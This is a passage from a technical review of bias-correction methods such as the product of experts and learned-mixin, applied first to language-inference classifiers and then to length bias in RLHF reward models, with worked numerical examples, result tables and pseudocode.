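|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.49 | 69.36 | 87.90 | 63.23 |
| Reweighting | 82.74 | 75.44 | 85.50 | 69.81 |
| Product of experts | 81.32 | 76.27 | 84.98 | 71.85 |
| Learned-mixin | 81.35 | 76.29 | 77.70 | 75.75 |
| Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 77.65 | 76.77 | 76.65 | 75.79 |
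| Ordinary, trained on random tokens | 78.94 | 78.94 | 78.86 | 78.86 |

In the Indicator version, the product of experts cuts the gap between the two tests from 17 points to 5. In the Dependent version it cuts the gap from 25 to 13, a smaller proportion, because it makes both of the errors that the subtraction identity predicts. The main model predicts against the token on inputs where the token is random. It must also still be using the token where the token is reliable, because with informative tokens it scores six points more than a model trained on random tokens. Averaged over all inputs, a correction with both errors may look about right.

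Learned-mixin reduces the gap to two points. The setup is close to ideal for this method because the main model can use a single marker to determine when to rely on the bias-only model, and real data rarely contain such a clear signal.

He and colleagues varied the strength of an artificial cue instead. They put the name of a label in front of each hypothesis and changed how often that label was correct. When it was correct in 90% of the training examples, ordinary models lost about 20 points of accuracy, while models trained with the correction lost at most about 5. The bias-only model in this test saw the whole hypothesis, to imitate a developer who knows roughly where the bias lies but not what it is. Because the hypothesis also contains legitimate evidence, the corrected models were less accurate than ordinary ones when there was no artificial cue.

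### The cost on ordinary data

Most of the gains above came with lower accuracy on data like the training set. Utama and colleagues repeated the HANS experiment with five training runs per method. The product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 61.1% to 69.2% but lowered its accuracy on the MNLI test set by 1.6 points. Most of the loss came from examples that the bias-only model could solve. Adding the bias-only model back at test time restored the lost accuracy but also brought back the poor result on HANS.

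Confidence regularisation reached 69.1% accuracy on HANS with no loss on MNLI. Part of that gain did not depend on the bias-only model, since training a copy of BERT on the original's predicted probabilities, without any bias-only model, raised HANS accuracy to 64.4%.

The remedy worked less well when the cue was stronger. Quora Question Pairs is a dataset for judging whether two questions mean the same thing, and word overlap alone gives the right answer for almost 80% of its training examples. Utama and colleagues tested the models trained on this dataset on PAWS, whose pairs share most of their words but usually differ in meaning.

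| Training method | Quora, duplicates | PAWS, duplicates | PAWS, non-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.4% | 96.9% | 9.8% |
| Product of experts | 80.8% | 71.0% | 49.9% |
| Learned-mixin | 77.5% | 69.7% | 51.7% |
| Confidence regularisation | 85.0% | 91.0% | 19.8% |

Every method recognises fewer true duplicates in exchange for rejecting more false ones, and confidence regularisation mostly makes both changes smaller. The bias-only model was right with more than 80% confidence on 53% of the Quora examples, compared with 12% on MNLI, so Quora had few examples left from which to learn anything else. Length is a much weaker cue in the preference datasets described earlier, so a bias-only model that sees only length should seldom be confident enough to remove a pair from training altogether.

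The loss of accuracy also depends on how much of the real task the bias-only model can do. He et al. tested a bias-only model that was given all the words of both sentences but not their order. It scored 81.2% on SNLI, an older entailment dataset. Training against it lowered BERT from 90.8% to 84.7% and ESIM, an earlier and less capable network, from 88.0% to 62.3%. A bias-only model given only the hypothesis scored 61.8%, and training against it lowered BERT by 1.0 point and ESIM by 1.7 points.

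Poor calibration accounts for some of the damage too. Xiong and colleagues found that the usual overlap model for MNLI was overconfident. They corrected its probabilities with a method that, unlike temperature scaling, can adjust each label separately, and cut its calibration error by more than half. The product of experts then scored 84.1% on MNLI, up from 82.8% and almost level with ordinary training at 84.2%. Its HANS score rose from 68.1% to 70.7%, but that gain is less certain than the one on MNLI because the standard deviations over five runs were 1.5 to 3.4 points.

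Calibrating the bias-only model does not always improve accuracy. One trained only on hypotheses was underconfident, so calibrating it strengthened the subtraction and lowered MNLI accuracy from 83.2% to 82.7%. Learned-mixin, whose gate already rescales the bias-only model, fell from 65.5% to 62.7% on HANS after calibration.

### Letting a small model find the cues

All these experiments required someone to identify the cue, or at least the part of the input that contained it. *Learning from Others' Mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) replaced the hand-made bias-only model with TinyBERT, a general language model with 4 million parameters, on the theory that a model this small learns mostly shortcuts. The 1,000 training examples on which TinyBERT was most confidently wrong reflected the two best-known biases in MNLI, though the researchers had specified neither. It answered "contradiction"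 in 46% of them, nearly always when the hypothesis contained a negation, and "entailment" in 51%, mostly when the sentences shared many words.

Training against TinyBERT raised BERT's accuracy on the non-entailment half of HANS from 26.7% to 56.4%. Accuracy fell from 98.1% to 81.1% on the entailment half, and from 84.5% to 81.4% on MNLI. Sanh and colleagues could recover much of the lost accuracy by mixing in some of the ordinary training loss, but this made the gain smaller. The tradeoff was worse on question answering, where BERT lost 5.6 points on SQuAD and gained about one on the adversarial version, perhaps because TinyBERT had learned useful knowledge there as well as shortcuts.

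The results depended heavily on the size of the weak model. When the weak model had 41 million parameters, BERT, the main model, got 97% of the non-entailment pairs in HANS right but only 3% of the entailment pairs. Its accuracy on MNLI dropped to 28%, below the 33% expected from guessing. The weak model had learned so much of the task that the main model learned to contradict its predictions. Without a named cue, there is no direct way to tell beforehand at what size the weak model will cause this problem.

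Later methods have varied the source of the bias-only model. Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, build it from the main model's shallow layers and train both together. They report competitive results on three tasks. *DBR* (2025) goes back to a separate network, with a single layer whose input is only the words strongly associated with a label. This network reached 97% accuracy on MNLI examples drawn from the training set, which *DBR* counts as evidence that it captures shortcuts well. In a product of experts, a bias-only model that accurate would leave the main model almost nothing to learn.

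### The cue remains inside the model

A model can stop relying on a cue in its answers and still represent it internally. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, tested for this with probes, simple classifiers trained on another model's internal representation. Each probe used BERT's representation of a sentence pair to predict one of three properties: whether the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis, whether it contains them as an unbroken sequence, and whether the hypothesis includes a negative word. They scored each probe by how much the representation compressed the information needed to state the property, where a score of 1 means the representation did not help.

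For word overlap on MNLI, BERT scored 1.9 before any training on the task, 3.2 after ordinary training and 4.0 after training with a product of experts. A model trained with the debiased focal loss against TinyBERT had the highest score, 4.9, and was also among the best on HANS. Strengthening the focal loss made the cue even easier to extract. In six of seven combinations of dataset and cue, models that did better on the challenge set also tended to expose the cue more, although each correlation rests on only six to eight models.

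One plausible reason is that a model must detect overlap to treat overlapping pairs differently. This is not strictly required, since two of the corrected models on SNLI improved on HANS while exposing the cue less than ordinary BERT did. Mendelson and Belinkov conclude that these methods make predictions less biased without making representations unbiased, and add that this need not be a defect. A reward model outputs only a score, so length information in its hidden layers does no harm by itself. But further training on biased comparisons could quickly restore the preference for length.

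### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

*UNMASK* reports a recent test on HANS in which the product of experts raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 63.8%, again with large differences between runs. Clark and colleagues measured 62.4% for ordinary BERT, ten points above the *UNMASK* baseline and a difference nearly as large as the gain. Scores from different papers therefore don't reliably show which variant is best.

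On VQA-CP, *Overcoming Language Priors for Visual Question Answering Based on Knowledge Distillation* (2025) improved the same type of main model by 21 points, compared with 13 for Clark and colleagues' best variant. *VTK-Bench* (2026) still treats reliance on language alone as a weakness of models that process images, and describes newer tests for it. One of these, VLind-Bench, first checks whether a model has the necessary knowledge and can perceive the image, so that failures of either kind do not count as bias.

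Removing an input does not always show what a model would guess without relying on it. *Cross-Image Contrastive Decoding* (2025) corrects already trained vision-language models as they generate text, using an estimate of what they would write from language alone. Substituting a different image gave a more useful estimate than leaving the image out, probably because these models had learned from text and images together.

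The problem persists in large language models. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) tested three on examples that each contain several biases, and they did far worse than on HANS. Debiasing methods helped, but accuracy on the hardest set stayed low. Larger models did better, so newer models may have narrowed the gap.

Knowledge about a cue may also fail to transfer between tasks. In *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models* (2025), Razor, a method that relies on prior knowledge of the bias, did worse on PAWS than ordinary fine-tuning. *UNMASK* guards against this by editing a suspected cue out of each text while keeping the meaning, then checking whether the model's prediction changes. BERT relied on nine of ten suspected cues in MNLI, and RoBERTa, a similar model, relied on six. In sentiment data, the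 check found no cue that the model relied on, and correcting for the suspected cues anyway did not help.

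## From class labels to pairwise preferences

A choice between two answers is a classification with two labels, "A is better" and "B is better", so the product of experts applies to it with little change. Let r(x, y) be the main model's score for answer y to prompt x, and let b(x, y) be the bias-only model's score, which depends only on cues such as length. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the main model gives A odds of exp(Δr) against B, where Δr = r(x, A) − r(x, B). The bias-only model gives odds of exp(Δb), where Δb = b(x, A) − b(x, B). Multiplying the two models' probabilities and rescaling them multiplies the odds, so the ensemble predicts

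P(A preferred to B) = σ(Δr + Δb)

Training minimises −log σ(Δr + Δb), with A as the chosen answer. Afterwards developers discard b and use r as the reward.

The pairwise form removes one complication of the original method, in which Clark and colleagues had to ignore how common each label was. Which answer counts as A is arbitrary, so the two labels are equally common by construction. For the same reason, the bias-only model must have no intercept, which would be a constant preference for whichever answer comes first. In code that always subtracts the rejected answer from the chosen one, the first answer is always the preferred one, so a free intercept would grow without limit and leave the main model nothing to learn.

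### Terms that depend only on the prompt

Adding any function f(x) of the prompt to a score leaves the difference unchanged:

[r(x, A) + f(x)] − [r(x, B) + f(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a term that depends on the prompt alone. Equivalent rewards produce the same preference probabilities and the same optimal policy under a KL penalty, so the choice of term does no harm in that setting.

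It does limit what a bias-only model can use. A feature of the prompt, such as whether the user asks for an explanation, has no effect by itself. It matters only when it changes the weight of a cue, for example

b(x, y) = (w₀ + w₁ · explanation(x)) · length(y)

where explanation(x) is 1 for such prompts and 0 otherwise. This model can learn that annotators favour length more strongly when a user wants an explanation.

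The cancellation also means that training does not make scores comparable between prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning theory, therefore recommends judging a reward model by accuracy on held-out pairs, calibration and downstream behaviour, not by its raw score.

### The procedure

The two-stage version follows He and colleagues, with differences between answers in place of class logits.

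```
Stage 1: fit the bias-only model
  for each pair (x, chosen, rejected):
      Δb   = b(x, chosen) − b(x, rejected)     # b sees only the cues
      loss = −log σ(Δb)
      update b
  freeze b

Stage 2: train the main model
  for each pair (x, chosen, rejected):
      Δr   = r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)     # r sees the full text
      Δb   = b(x, chosen) − b(x, rejected)
      loss = −log σ(Δr + Δb)
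      update r only

Use: reward(x, y) = r(x, y)
```

On Stack, the dataset of technical questions, the longer answer wins 59.6% of comparisons. A bias-only model whose only input is which answer is longer learns a logit of 0.39 in favour of the longer one. At the start of the second stage, Δr is about zero, and the slope of the loss has a magnitude of 0.40 for pairs the longer answer won and 0.60 for pairs the shorter answer won, compared with 0.50 for both in ordinary training. The average push towards longer answers is then zero, as it was for word overlap.

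Training may take longer than usual. He et al. found that their corrected classifiers converged slowly, so they trained BERT for eight epochs instead of four and their smaller networks for 80 instead of 30.

Adding b to the logit assumes that the bias multiplies annotators' odds by the same factor however much the answers differ in quality. A b of 0.39 multiplies the odds of choosing the longer answer by 1.48, which raises a 50% chance of choosing it to 60% and a 90% chance to 93%. If annotators use length only to break ties between answers that seem equally good, the bias is larger than this for close pairs and absent for the rest, and no fixed b(x, y) describes it exactly.

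### A formula that takes logarithms of scores

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, applied the product of experts to length bias in reward models. They write the combined reward as

r̂(x, y) = softmax[log r(x, y) + log b(x, y)]

and then train on −log σ(r̂(x, chosen) − r̂(x, rejected)). The first line copies the formula for classifiers, in which the logarithms apply to probabilities and are always defined. A reward model's score comes from a linear layer and can be any real number, and a negative number has no real logarithm. Negative scores do occur: one of the corrected reward models that Shen and colleagues trained gave the outputs of one policy an average of −0.422.

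Making the scores positive would not solve the problem, because a product depends on where the scale has its zero. Scores of 2 and 1 have a ratio of 2. Adding 10 to both reduces the ratio to 1.09, although the Bradley–Terry model treats the two cases as identical. The softmax is also a problem because it normalises over several alternatives, and each answer has only one score. If it were applied across the two answers, each r̂ would lie between 0 and 1, so their difference could never exceed 1 and the loss could not fall below 0.31, even for the clearest preference.

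Using exponentials corrects the formula. In the Bradley–Terry model, the positive quantity for an answer is exp(r), and multiplying it by exp(b) gives exp(r + b). The scores themselves should therefore replace the logarithms in Shen and colleagues' formula, and the sigmoid of the summed differences should replace the softmax. Their formula does not establish what their code computed, so their results are evidence for the additive method only if the code added the scores.

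### Why joint training leaves the split open

Freezing b gives the main model a definite target, the full preference minus b. Shen and colleagues instead train both models together on one loss. Even in its corrected form, that loss depends only on the sum r + b, so any amount of the score can shift from one model to the other without changing any prediction.

Suppose A has 300 words and B has 100, and the ensemble gives them total scores of 2.5 and 1.9. If the annotator chose A, the loss is 0.44. The table shows three ways to divide the same totals.

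| Where the length preference ends up | r for A, B | b for A, B | r + b for A, B | Loss | Preference of r alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the bias-only model | 1.0, 1.4 | 1.5, 0.5 | 2.5, 1.9 | 0.44 | B, 60% |
| In the main model | 2.5, 1.9 | 0, 0 | 2.5, 1.9 | 0.44 | A, 65% |
| Counted twice over in the bias-only model | −0.5, 0.9 | 3.0, 1.0 | 2.5, 1.9 | 0.44 | B, 80% |

These cases have the same loss, but they give different rewards once developers discard b. In the second row, the main model keeps the whole length preference, and in the third it penalises length.

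*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) proves a general version of this result. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The implicit reward for an answer is λ times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the starting policy. *BA-DPO* adds a parameter for each annotator's bias toward a declared attribute, such as being the longer answer. If enough annotators judge the same pairs, the comparisons determine how the annotators' biases differ but not their average, because a bias that all annotators share produces the same comparisons as an attribute that makes answers better.

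The choice of split strongly affects the policy. Moving an amount c from the bias to the reward multiplies the policy's odds of producing an answer with the attribute, rather than its counterpart without it, by exp(c/λ). At λ = 0.1, a typical value, moving 0.5 multiplies the odds by about 148.

### What can fix the split

The main model can still learn length even if the bias-only model is restricted to length so that it can't learn content. The same problem arises in regressions that add a linear term to a neural network with the same inputs. *Semi-Structured Deep Distributional Regression* (Rügamer, Kolb and Klein, 2020) solves it with a projection that removes from the network's last hidden layer whatever a linear function of the chosen inputs can explain, so that only the linear term can account for it. In a reward model, this would assign to b everything that length predicts linearly,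 including any extra quality of longer answers. The split would be unique but not necessarily correct. Adding more cues makes this problem worse, and with more cues than observations the projection leaves nothing for the network.

Differences in capacity and training speed provide a weaker constraint. Shen and colleagues pair a main model of 7 billion parameters with a bias-only model of 560 million, and add random noise to the smaller model's input. They also give the smaller model a higher learning rate. They describe it as typically three times the main model's, but the rates they list differ by a factor of 1.6. These measures make the small model more likely to learn length first, but the large model can still learn it too.

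Ferrara and colleagues also leave it to training to split the shared preference between the bias parameters and the policy. They start the bias parameters at zero and the policy at its reference, and in their experiments the shared preference went mostly into the bias parameters. This outcome is somewhat stable, since a shared parameter reached the same value whether it started at zero or at an estimate from the data. But it depends on how they parameterize the biases. With a separate parameter for each of 227 annotators and no shared one, the average bias reached only 61% of the shared parameter's value for length and 50% for formatting. The two versions can represent the same biases, but each separate parameter learns only from its own annotator's comparisons and moves too slowly.

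A penalty can define the desired split explicitly. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward model with two output layers, or heads, on the same network, one for quality and one for length. The pairwise loss applies to their sum. Added terms push the quality head's correlation with length towards zero and the length head's towards one, and another term keeps the two heads' weights orthogonal. The resulting split depends on the assumption that quality is uncorrelated with length.

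The correlation is computed over all answers in a training batch, so it can be zero even when the model rewards length. Suppose the answers to one prompt have 100 and 200 words and scores of 0 and 1, while the answers to another have 300 and 400 words and scores of −0.5 and 0.5. The correlation between score and length is zero, yet for each prompt the model scores the longer answer one point higher, which gives it a 73% predicted probability of being preferred. The model can get this result by lowering all scores for prompts that tend to get long answers, which doesn't change the pairwise loss. Computing the correlation on differences between answers to the same prompt would prevent this.

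The simplest way to train both models at once is to give each its own loss, as Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues do. The bias-only model then converges to what it would have learned alone, and the division between what the two models learn is as clear as when the bias-only model is frozen. Shen and colleagues cite this method as a precedent but use one loss for both models.

Even when a method gives a definite split between length bias and quality, the split can be wrong. On a dataset labeled by real annotators, Ferrara and colleagues estimated a length bias of 0.99 from the comparisons alone, which counts every win of the longer answer as bias. Joint training gave estimates between 0.69 and 0.81, depending on the model. A frozen bias-only model would subtract roughly 0.99. Neither estimate measures how much of the preference for longer answers annotators would have kept at equal quality.

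### Subtracting during or after training

As with class labels, subtracting b from the scores of a finished reward model can give the same reward as training with a frozen b, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. The two agree if they use the same b, both models are flexible enough, and both have converged to the true log-odds of the annotators' choices.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) states it for classifiers with very unequal class frequencies. Subtracting the logarithm of a class's frequency yields unbiased predictions only if the trained classifier reproduces the training distribution. This is unattainable in practice, but the classifier must still meet the weaker requirement of being calibrated.

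A poorly calibrated reward model gives scores on the wrong scale. On Stack, the logit for the longer answer is 0.39. If a finished model is overconfident and all its score differences are twice the true log-odds, it scores the longer answer 0.78 higher, and subtracting 0.39 removes only half the bias. If its differences are half the true log-odds, the same subtraction turns a preference of 0.19 for the longer answer into one of 0.19 for the shorter. Fitting a single scale factor on held-out pairs before subtracting would correct both errors, but it could not restore subtler features that the model never learned because it relied on length.

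### Which gates preserve a single score

In learned-mixin, the gate that scales the bias-only model's contribution takes the whole example as input. In preference data, an example includes both answers, and a gate that depends on both can make it impossible to assign each answer a single reward.

A gate g(x) that depends only on the prompt causes no difficulty, because the sum remains a difference between two scores:

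Δr + g(x) · Δb = [r(x, A) + g(x) · b(x, A)] − [r(x, B) + g(x) · b(x, B)]

Subtracting g(x) · b(x, y) from a full reward leaves another reward. The gate g(x) suits a dataset in which annotators favour length in explanations but not in yes-or-no answers.

A gate g(x, A, B) cannot be decomposed this way. Suppose three answers have full scores of 0.5, 0 and 0, and bias scores of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose also that the gate is open for two of the pairs and closed for the third.

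| Comparison | Full preference | Δb | Gate | Preference after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| B over C | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.0 |
| A over C | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

After subtraction, B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C. Scoring each answer with a single number cannot produce this cycle. A main model with a single output could only approximate these preferences, and the subtraction identity would no longer describe what it had learned.

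A gate g(x, y) that takes one answer at a time keeps a single score for each answer, but it also gives the bias-only side access to the answer's content, and that side is supposed to use only cues. The annotator-specific weights in *BA-DPO* keep the single score without giving that access, because each comparison has one annotator and the weight does not depend on the text.

Even a prompt gate can shrink towards zero if it trains on the ensemble's loss, as learned-mixin's gate did in the reading-comprehension test. The main model would then keep the length preference. Developers can prevent this by fitting the gate in the first stage, with the bias-only model's own loss, and freezing it along with b.

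### Reward scale and the KL penalty

Subtracting a bias usually changes how widely the scores spread, and this affects the policy even when the ranking of answers hardly changes. Rafailov and colleagues give the policy that maximises reward minus λ times the KL divergence:

policy(y | x) ∝ starting policy(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / λ)

Only the ratio r/λ matters, so shrinking every score by 20% has the same effect as raising λ by 25%. In the invented example from the first section, where the policy's answers grew by 50/λ words, the smaller scores would reduce the growth to 40/λ words, but the reward model would be just as biased as before. Shorter outputs at the same λ are therefore weak evidence that a correction has worked.

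In the same example, quality contributes a variance of 1 to the score and length contributes 0.25, so an exact correction for length lowers the total variance from 1.25 to 1. If the scores are normally distributed, the optimal policy's KL divergence from its starting point is the variance divided by 2λ². At the same λ, the corrected policy therefore has a 20% lower KL divergence but gains just as much quality. If developers first rescale both rewards to a standard deviation of one, the corrected reward instead raises quality 12% more than the uncorrected one. A fair comparison matches the policies on KL divergence or tries a range of λ for each reward.

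Ferrara and colleagues found that ordinary DPO lengthened answers by 96 tokens in their smaller model, which was trained on comparisons by real annotators. The bias parameters removed 45% to 51% of that increase. The KL divergence was practically the same, about 0.033 per token, so a smaller overall drift does not explain the shorter answers.

Shen and colleagues normalise the rewards and clip them to a fixed range before reinforcement learning, and *ODIN* tests similar clipping. Clipping the raw score makes terms that depend only on the prompt matter again, because they affect which answers reach the limit. After subtracting a bias, developers should centre the scores for each prompt and choose a new limit.

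## Deciding how much of the length effect to remove

A bias-only model whose only input is length learns how often longer answers win. How much of the length effect developers should subtract depends on why longer answers win, which the model doesn't learn.

### Why longer answers win

Annotators may prefer an answer simply because it is longer. For example, someone who skims two answers may take the longer one's length as a sign of effort. This is the direct length effect, the change in preference that length causes when quality stays the same.

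Longer answers may also contain more of what the user asked for. Explaining a missing step makes an answer both better and longer, so the content affects both the answer's length and whether it is chosen. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example from product reviews, in which an enthusiastic customer writes a longer, more detailed review, and the detail makes it more helpful.

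Finally, some prompts call for both length and care. The prompt cancels out of the comparison, but it can change how closely length and quality are related. The better answer is usually the longer one when a user asks for a proof, but often not when the user asks a yes-or-no question.

Only the direct effect of length on the reward is plainly unwanted. A reward model that also loses the other associations with length will give too little reward to answers that are long because they are complete.

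### A worked example

Take the differences in quality and in length between two answers, and scale each to a standard deviation of one. Suppose they are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.6, and that annotators choose according to

logit = quality + 0.5 · length

The direct length effect is 0.5. At equal quality, annotators prefer an answer that is one unit longer 62% of the time.

A bias-only model sees length but not quality. An answer one unit longer is also 0.6 units better on average, so its average logit is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. The slope that a logistic model learns is a little lower. Quality still varies among pairs with the same length difference, with a variance of 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, and averaging over this variation pulls the probabilities towards 50%:

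slope ≈ 1.1 / √(1 + π · 0.64 / 8) ≈ 0.98

About half of this slope comes from quality. When developers freeze the bias-only model and train the main model alongside it, the main model converges to

quality + 0.5 · length − 0.98 · length = quality − 0.48 · length

This overcorrects, so the reward now penalises length at equal quality almost as strongly as the annotators favoured it. The main model assigns a probability of 0.38 to an answer being preferred over an equally good one that is one unit shorter. If the longer answer is also 0.6 units better, the probability rises to 0.53, although annotators would choose it 75% of the time.

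Least squares removes more of the length effect. If developers regress the annotators' logits on length and keep the residuals, the slope is 1.1 and the reward becomes quality minus 0.6 times length. This reward is uncorrelated with length but still penalises it. The table compares four rewards on the same pairs. Its last two columns show approximately how often each reward agrees with the annotators on longer-chosen pairs, where they preferred the longer answer, and on shorter-chosen pairs.

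| Reward | Correlation with length | Correlation with quality | Prefers one unit longer, equal quality | Prefers one unit longer, 0.6 better | Accuracy, longer-chosen | Accuracy, shorter-chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' own: quality + 0.5 · length | 0.81 | 0.96 | 62% | 75% | 89% | 38% |
| Quality alone | 0.60 | 1.00 | 50% | 65% | 81% | 51% |
| Product of experts: quality − 0.48 · length | 0.15 | 0.88 | 38% | 53% | 65% | 66% |
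| Least squares: quality − 0.6 · length | 0.00 | 0.80 | 35% | 50% | 59% | 69% |

A perfect measure of quality correlates with length at 0.60 here, so a correlation of zero is the wrong target. Like the newer models that Fein and colleagues tested, the product-of-experts reward penalises length even though its scores correlate positively with length.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a reward model with a penalty on the correlation between its scores and a fitted function of length. It was less accurate than an ordinary reward model on longer-chosen pairs, which made up 58% of their test set, and more accurate on shorter-chosen pairs. They argue that the lower accuracy on longer-chosen pairs does not mean the model is worse at telling good answers from bad, because a model that ranked answers by length alone would get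 all of those pairs right. In the worked example, that argument applies to the fall from 89% to 81%, but not to the further fall to 65%, where the reward loses real information about quality. When longer answers tend to be better, equal accuracy on both kinds of pair is not a sign of an unbiased reward. In the example, the two accuracies are almost equal for the overcorrected reward and far apart for the perfect one.

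### One slope, several explanations

The length-only slope does not show how much of it is a direct effect of length. For example, each set of annotators in the next table would produce a slope of about 0.98.

| Annotators' logit | Correlation of quality and length | Main model after subtraction | Prefers one unit longer, equal quality | Slope that should be subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| quality + 0.5 · length | 0.6 | quality − 0.48 · length | 38% | 0.5 |
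| quality + 1.16 · length | 0 | quality + 0.18 · length | 54% | 1.16 |
| 2.9 · quality | 0.6 | 2.9 · quality − 0.98 · length | 27% | 0 |

If quality and length are unrelated, the whole slope is a direct effect of length, but subtracting it still leaves some bias because variation in quality has flattened the slope. If annotators respond only to quality, the same subtraction penalizes length even though there was no bias to remove.

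Reading the full text does not show how much of the length effect is bias, because Ferrara and colleagues proved that a bias shared by all annotators produces the same comparisons as a real gain in quality. Similarly, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) prove in *RRM* that in the extreme case where quality and an artifact such as length are perfectly correlated, a model in which the artifact directly affects preferences fits the data as well as a model in which it does not.

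The most direct way to supply what the comparisons lack is to add rewrites that change an answer's length but not its content. If annotators compare answers with padded versions of the same answers, quality is equal within each pair, so a length-only model fitted to these pairs learns the slope of 0.5. About 425 comparisons with a length difference of one unit would estimate this slope with a standard error of 0.1. The main difficulty is writing padding that changes only the length.

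With quality labels, such as separate ratings for correctness and completeness, a regression can estimate the effects of length and quality together. But errors in the labels inflate the estimated length effect, because length is correlated with the quality that the labels miss. If the labels in the worked example had random errors with a standard deviation of 0.8, the regression would estimate a length slope of about 0.75 instead of 0.5.

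*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates the same problem inside a reward model. A hidden factor raises both the quality and the length of an answer. Preference depends only on quality, but the reward model receives a noisy measure of quality and so gives length a positive weight, which a policy could exploit by adding words. A causal estimator brings that weight close to zero. This is correct in the simulation, where length has no true effect on preference, but developers cannot assume the same is true of their annotators.

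Pairs matched on quality, such as two correct solutions to the same problem, need no regression, but the match has to be close because one correct solution may explain a step more clearly than the other and win for that reason.

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, prove that, under certain conditions, a model can recover the length-independent factors behind an answer from only its text and length. This does not solve the problem when quality itself is correlated with length. In the worked example, the part of quality that is independent of length is quality minus 0.6 times length, which is again the least-squares residual. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues also prove a result that uses differences between annotators' biases instead of a measure of length. It assumes that no bias is shared by all annotators, so it does not apply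 if they all prefer longer answers.

### Whether length is a spurious feature

He and colleagues defend subtraction with a remark about language inference: "It is not the features that are biased but their relation with the label." They accept lower accuracy on data like the training set because they expect that relation to change between training and use. With reward models, the policy can cause the change. Extra words often come with extra content in the training pairs, but a policy trained to raise the score can learn to add words without adding content.

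*Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) distinguishes two senses in which researchers use "spurious". In the first, every simple correlation between a single feature and the label is spurious. In the worked example, this sense leads to the least-squares residual as the reward, which has no correlation with length but falls as padding grows. In the second, a correlation is spurious if it has no direct causal explanation. This sense leads to quality alone as the reward, which correlates with length but does not change when someone pads an answer.

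Veitch and colleagues use the causal sense, calling a predictor counterfactually invariant to a feature if changing that feature, with all else fixed, never changes the prediction. Ordinary data doesn't include the same answer at two lengths, so they derive patterns that an invariant predictor must show in the data that is available. Depending on the causal structure, its output must be independent of the feature either overall or among examples with the same label. Enforcing the wrong pattern can discard more information than necessary, and even enforcing the right one does not guarantee invariance.

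A reward can ignore padding completely without being independent of length, because adding a step to an answer also makes it longer. Veitch and colleagues use causal diagrams that omit this kind of effect, with no arrow from the content to the feature. They leave it to the analyst to judge which associations are spurious in a given application.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, classify features by two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature did. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label. Both are low for a director's name in a film review, so a model should ignore the name. Negation in an entailment task is often necessary but not sufficient, because its effect depends on the other words. They mention text length as a possible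 feature but don't classify it. Length seems to belong partly to each type, because padding is irrelevant but a complete proof needs more than ten words.

Their experiments show that treating a necessary feature as irrelevant can reduce accuracy. When they removed information about word overlap from RoBERTa's internal representation, the model's accuracy fell sharply on the examples most affected. Removing an artificial cue, two exclamation marks at the end of a sentence, made little difference. Balancing the labels did not make accuracy independent of overlap either. Models trained only on high-overlap pairs with balanced labels still did poorly on low-overlap pairs, probably because those require other knowledge. Singhal and colleagues lost accuracy when they balanced preference data by length, perhaps partly because doing so treated a necessary feature as irrelevant.

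### Padding, detail and truncation

Experiments with edited answers can separate the direct effect of length from the value of content. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, had GPT-4 answer the AlpacaEval prompts in several styles and then compare these answers with its normal ones. Detailed answers did better than normal ones, and concise answers did worse. But pasting the same answer three times in a row, or filling an answer with broad, unrelated details, brought its win rate below 50%.

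Hu and colleagues conclude that length affects the win rate mainly through the amount of information, which they measure by conditional entropy. Their results support this explanation but do not rule out a direct effect of length. A text that repeats itself three times is obviously flawed as well as long, and the penalty for repetition could hide a modest preference for long answers.

They also propose comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length. Direct preference optimization improved the TÜLU 2 models less on these comparisons than on the ordinary benchmark, so length accounted for some of the apparent gain. Matching on length is useful for evaluation, but it does not measure the direct effect of length, which requires matching on quality. It also gives an answer no credit for information that makes it longer.

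*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tests padding and completeness separately, using five language models as judges. Fifty pairs compare an answer averaging 64 words with an expanded version averaging 178 words that should add no new facts. Another 25 pairs compare a complete answer of about 485 words with the same text cut to about 182. The padding score in the table is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the longer answer minus the share in which it prefers the shorter. The formatting score is the share in which it prefers Markdown minus the share in which it prefers plain prose with the same content.

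| Judge | Padding score | Prefers complete to truncated answer | Formatting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 88% | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% | +0.68 |

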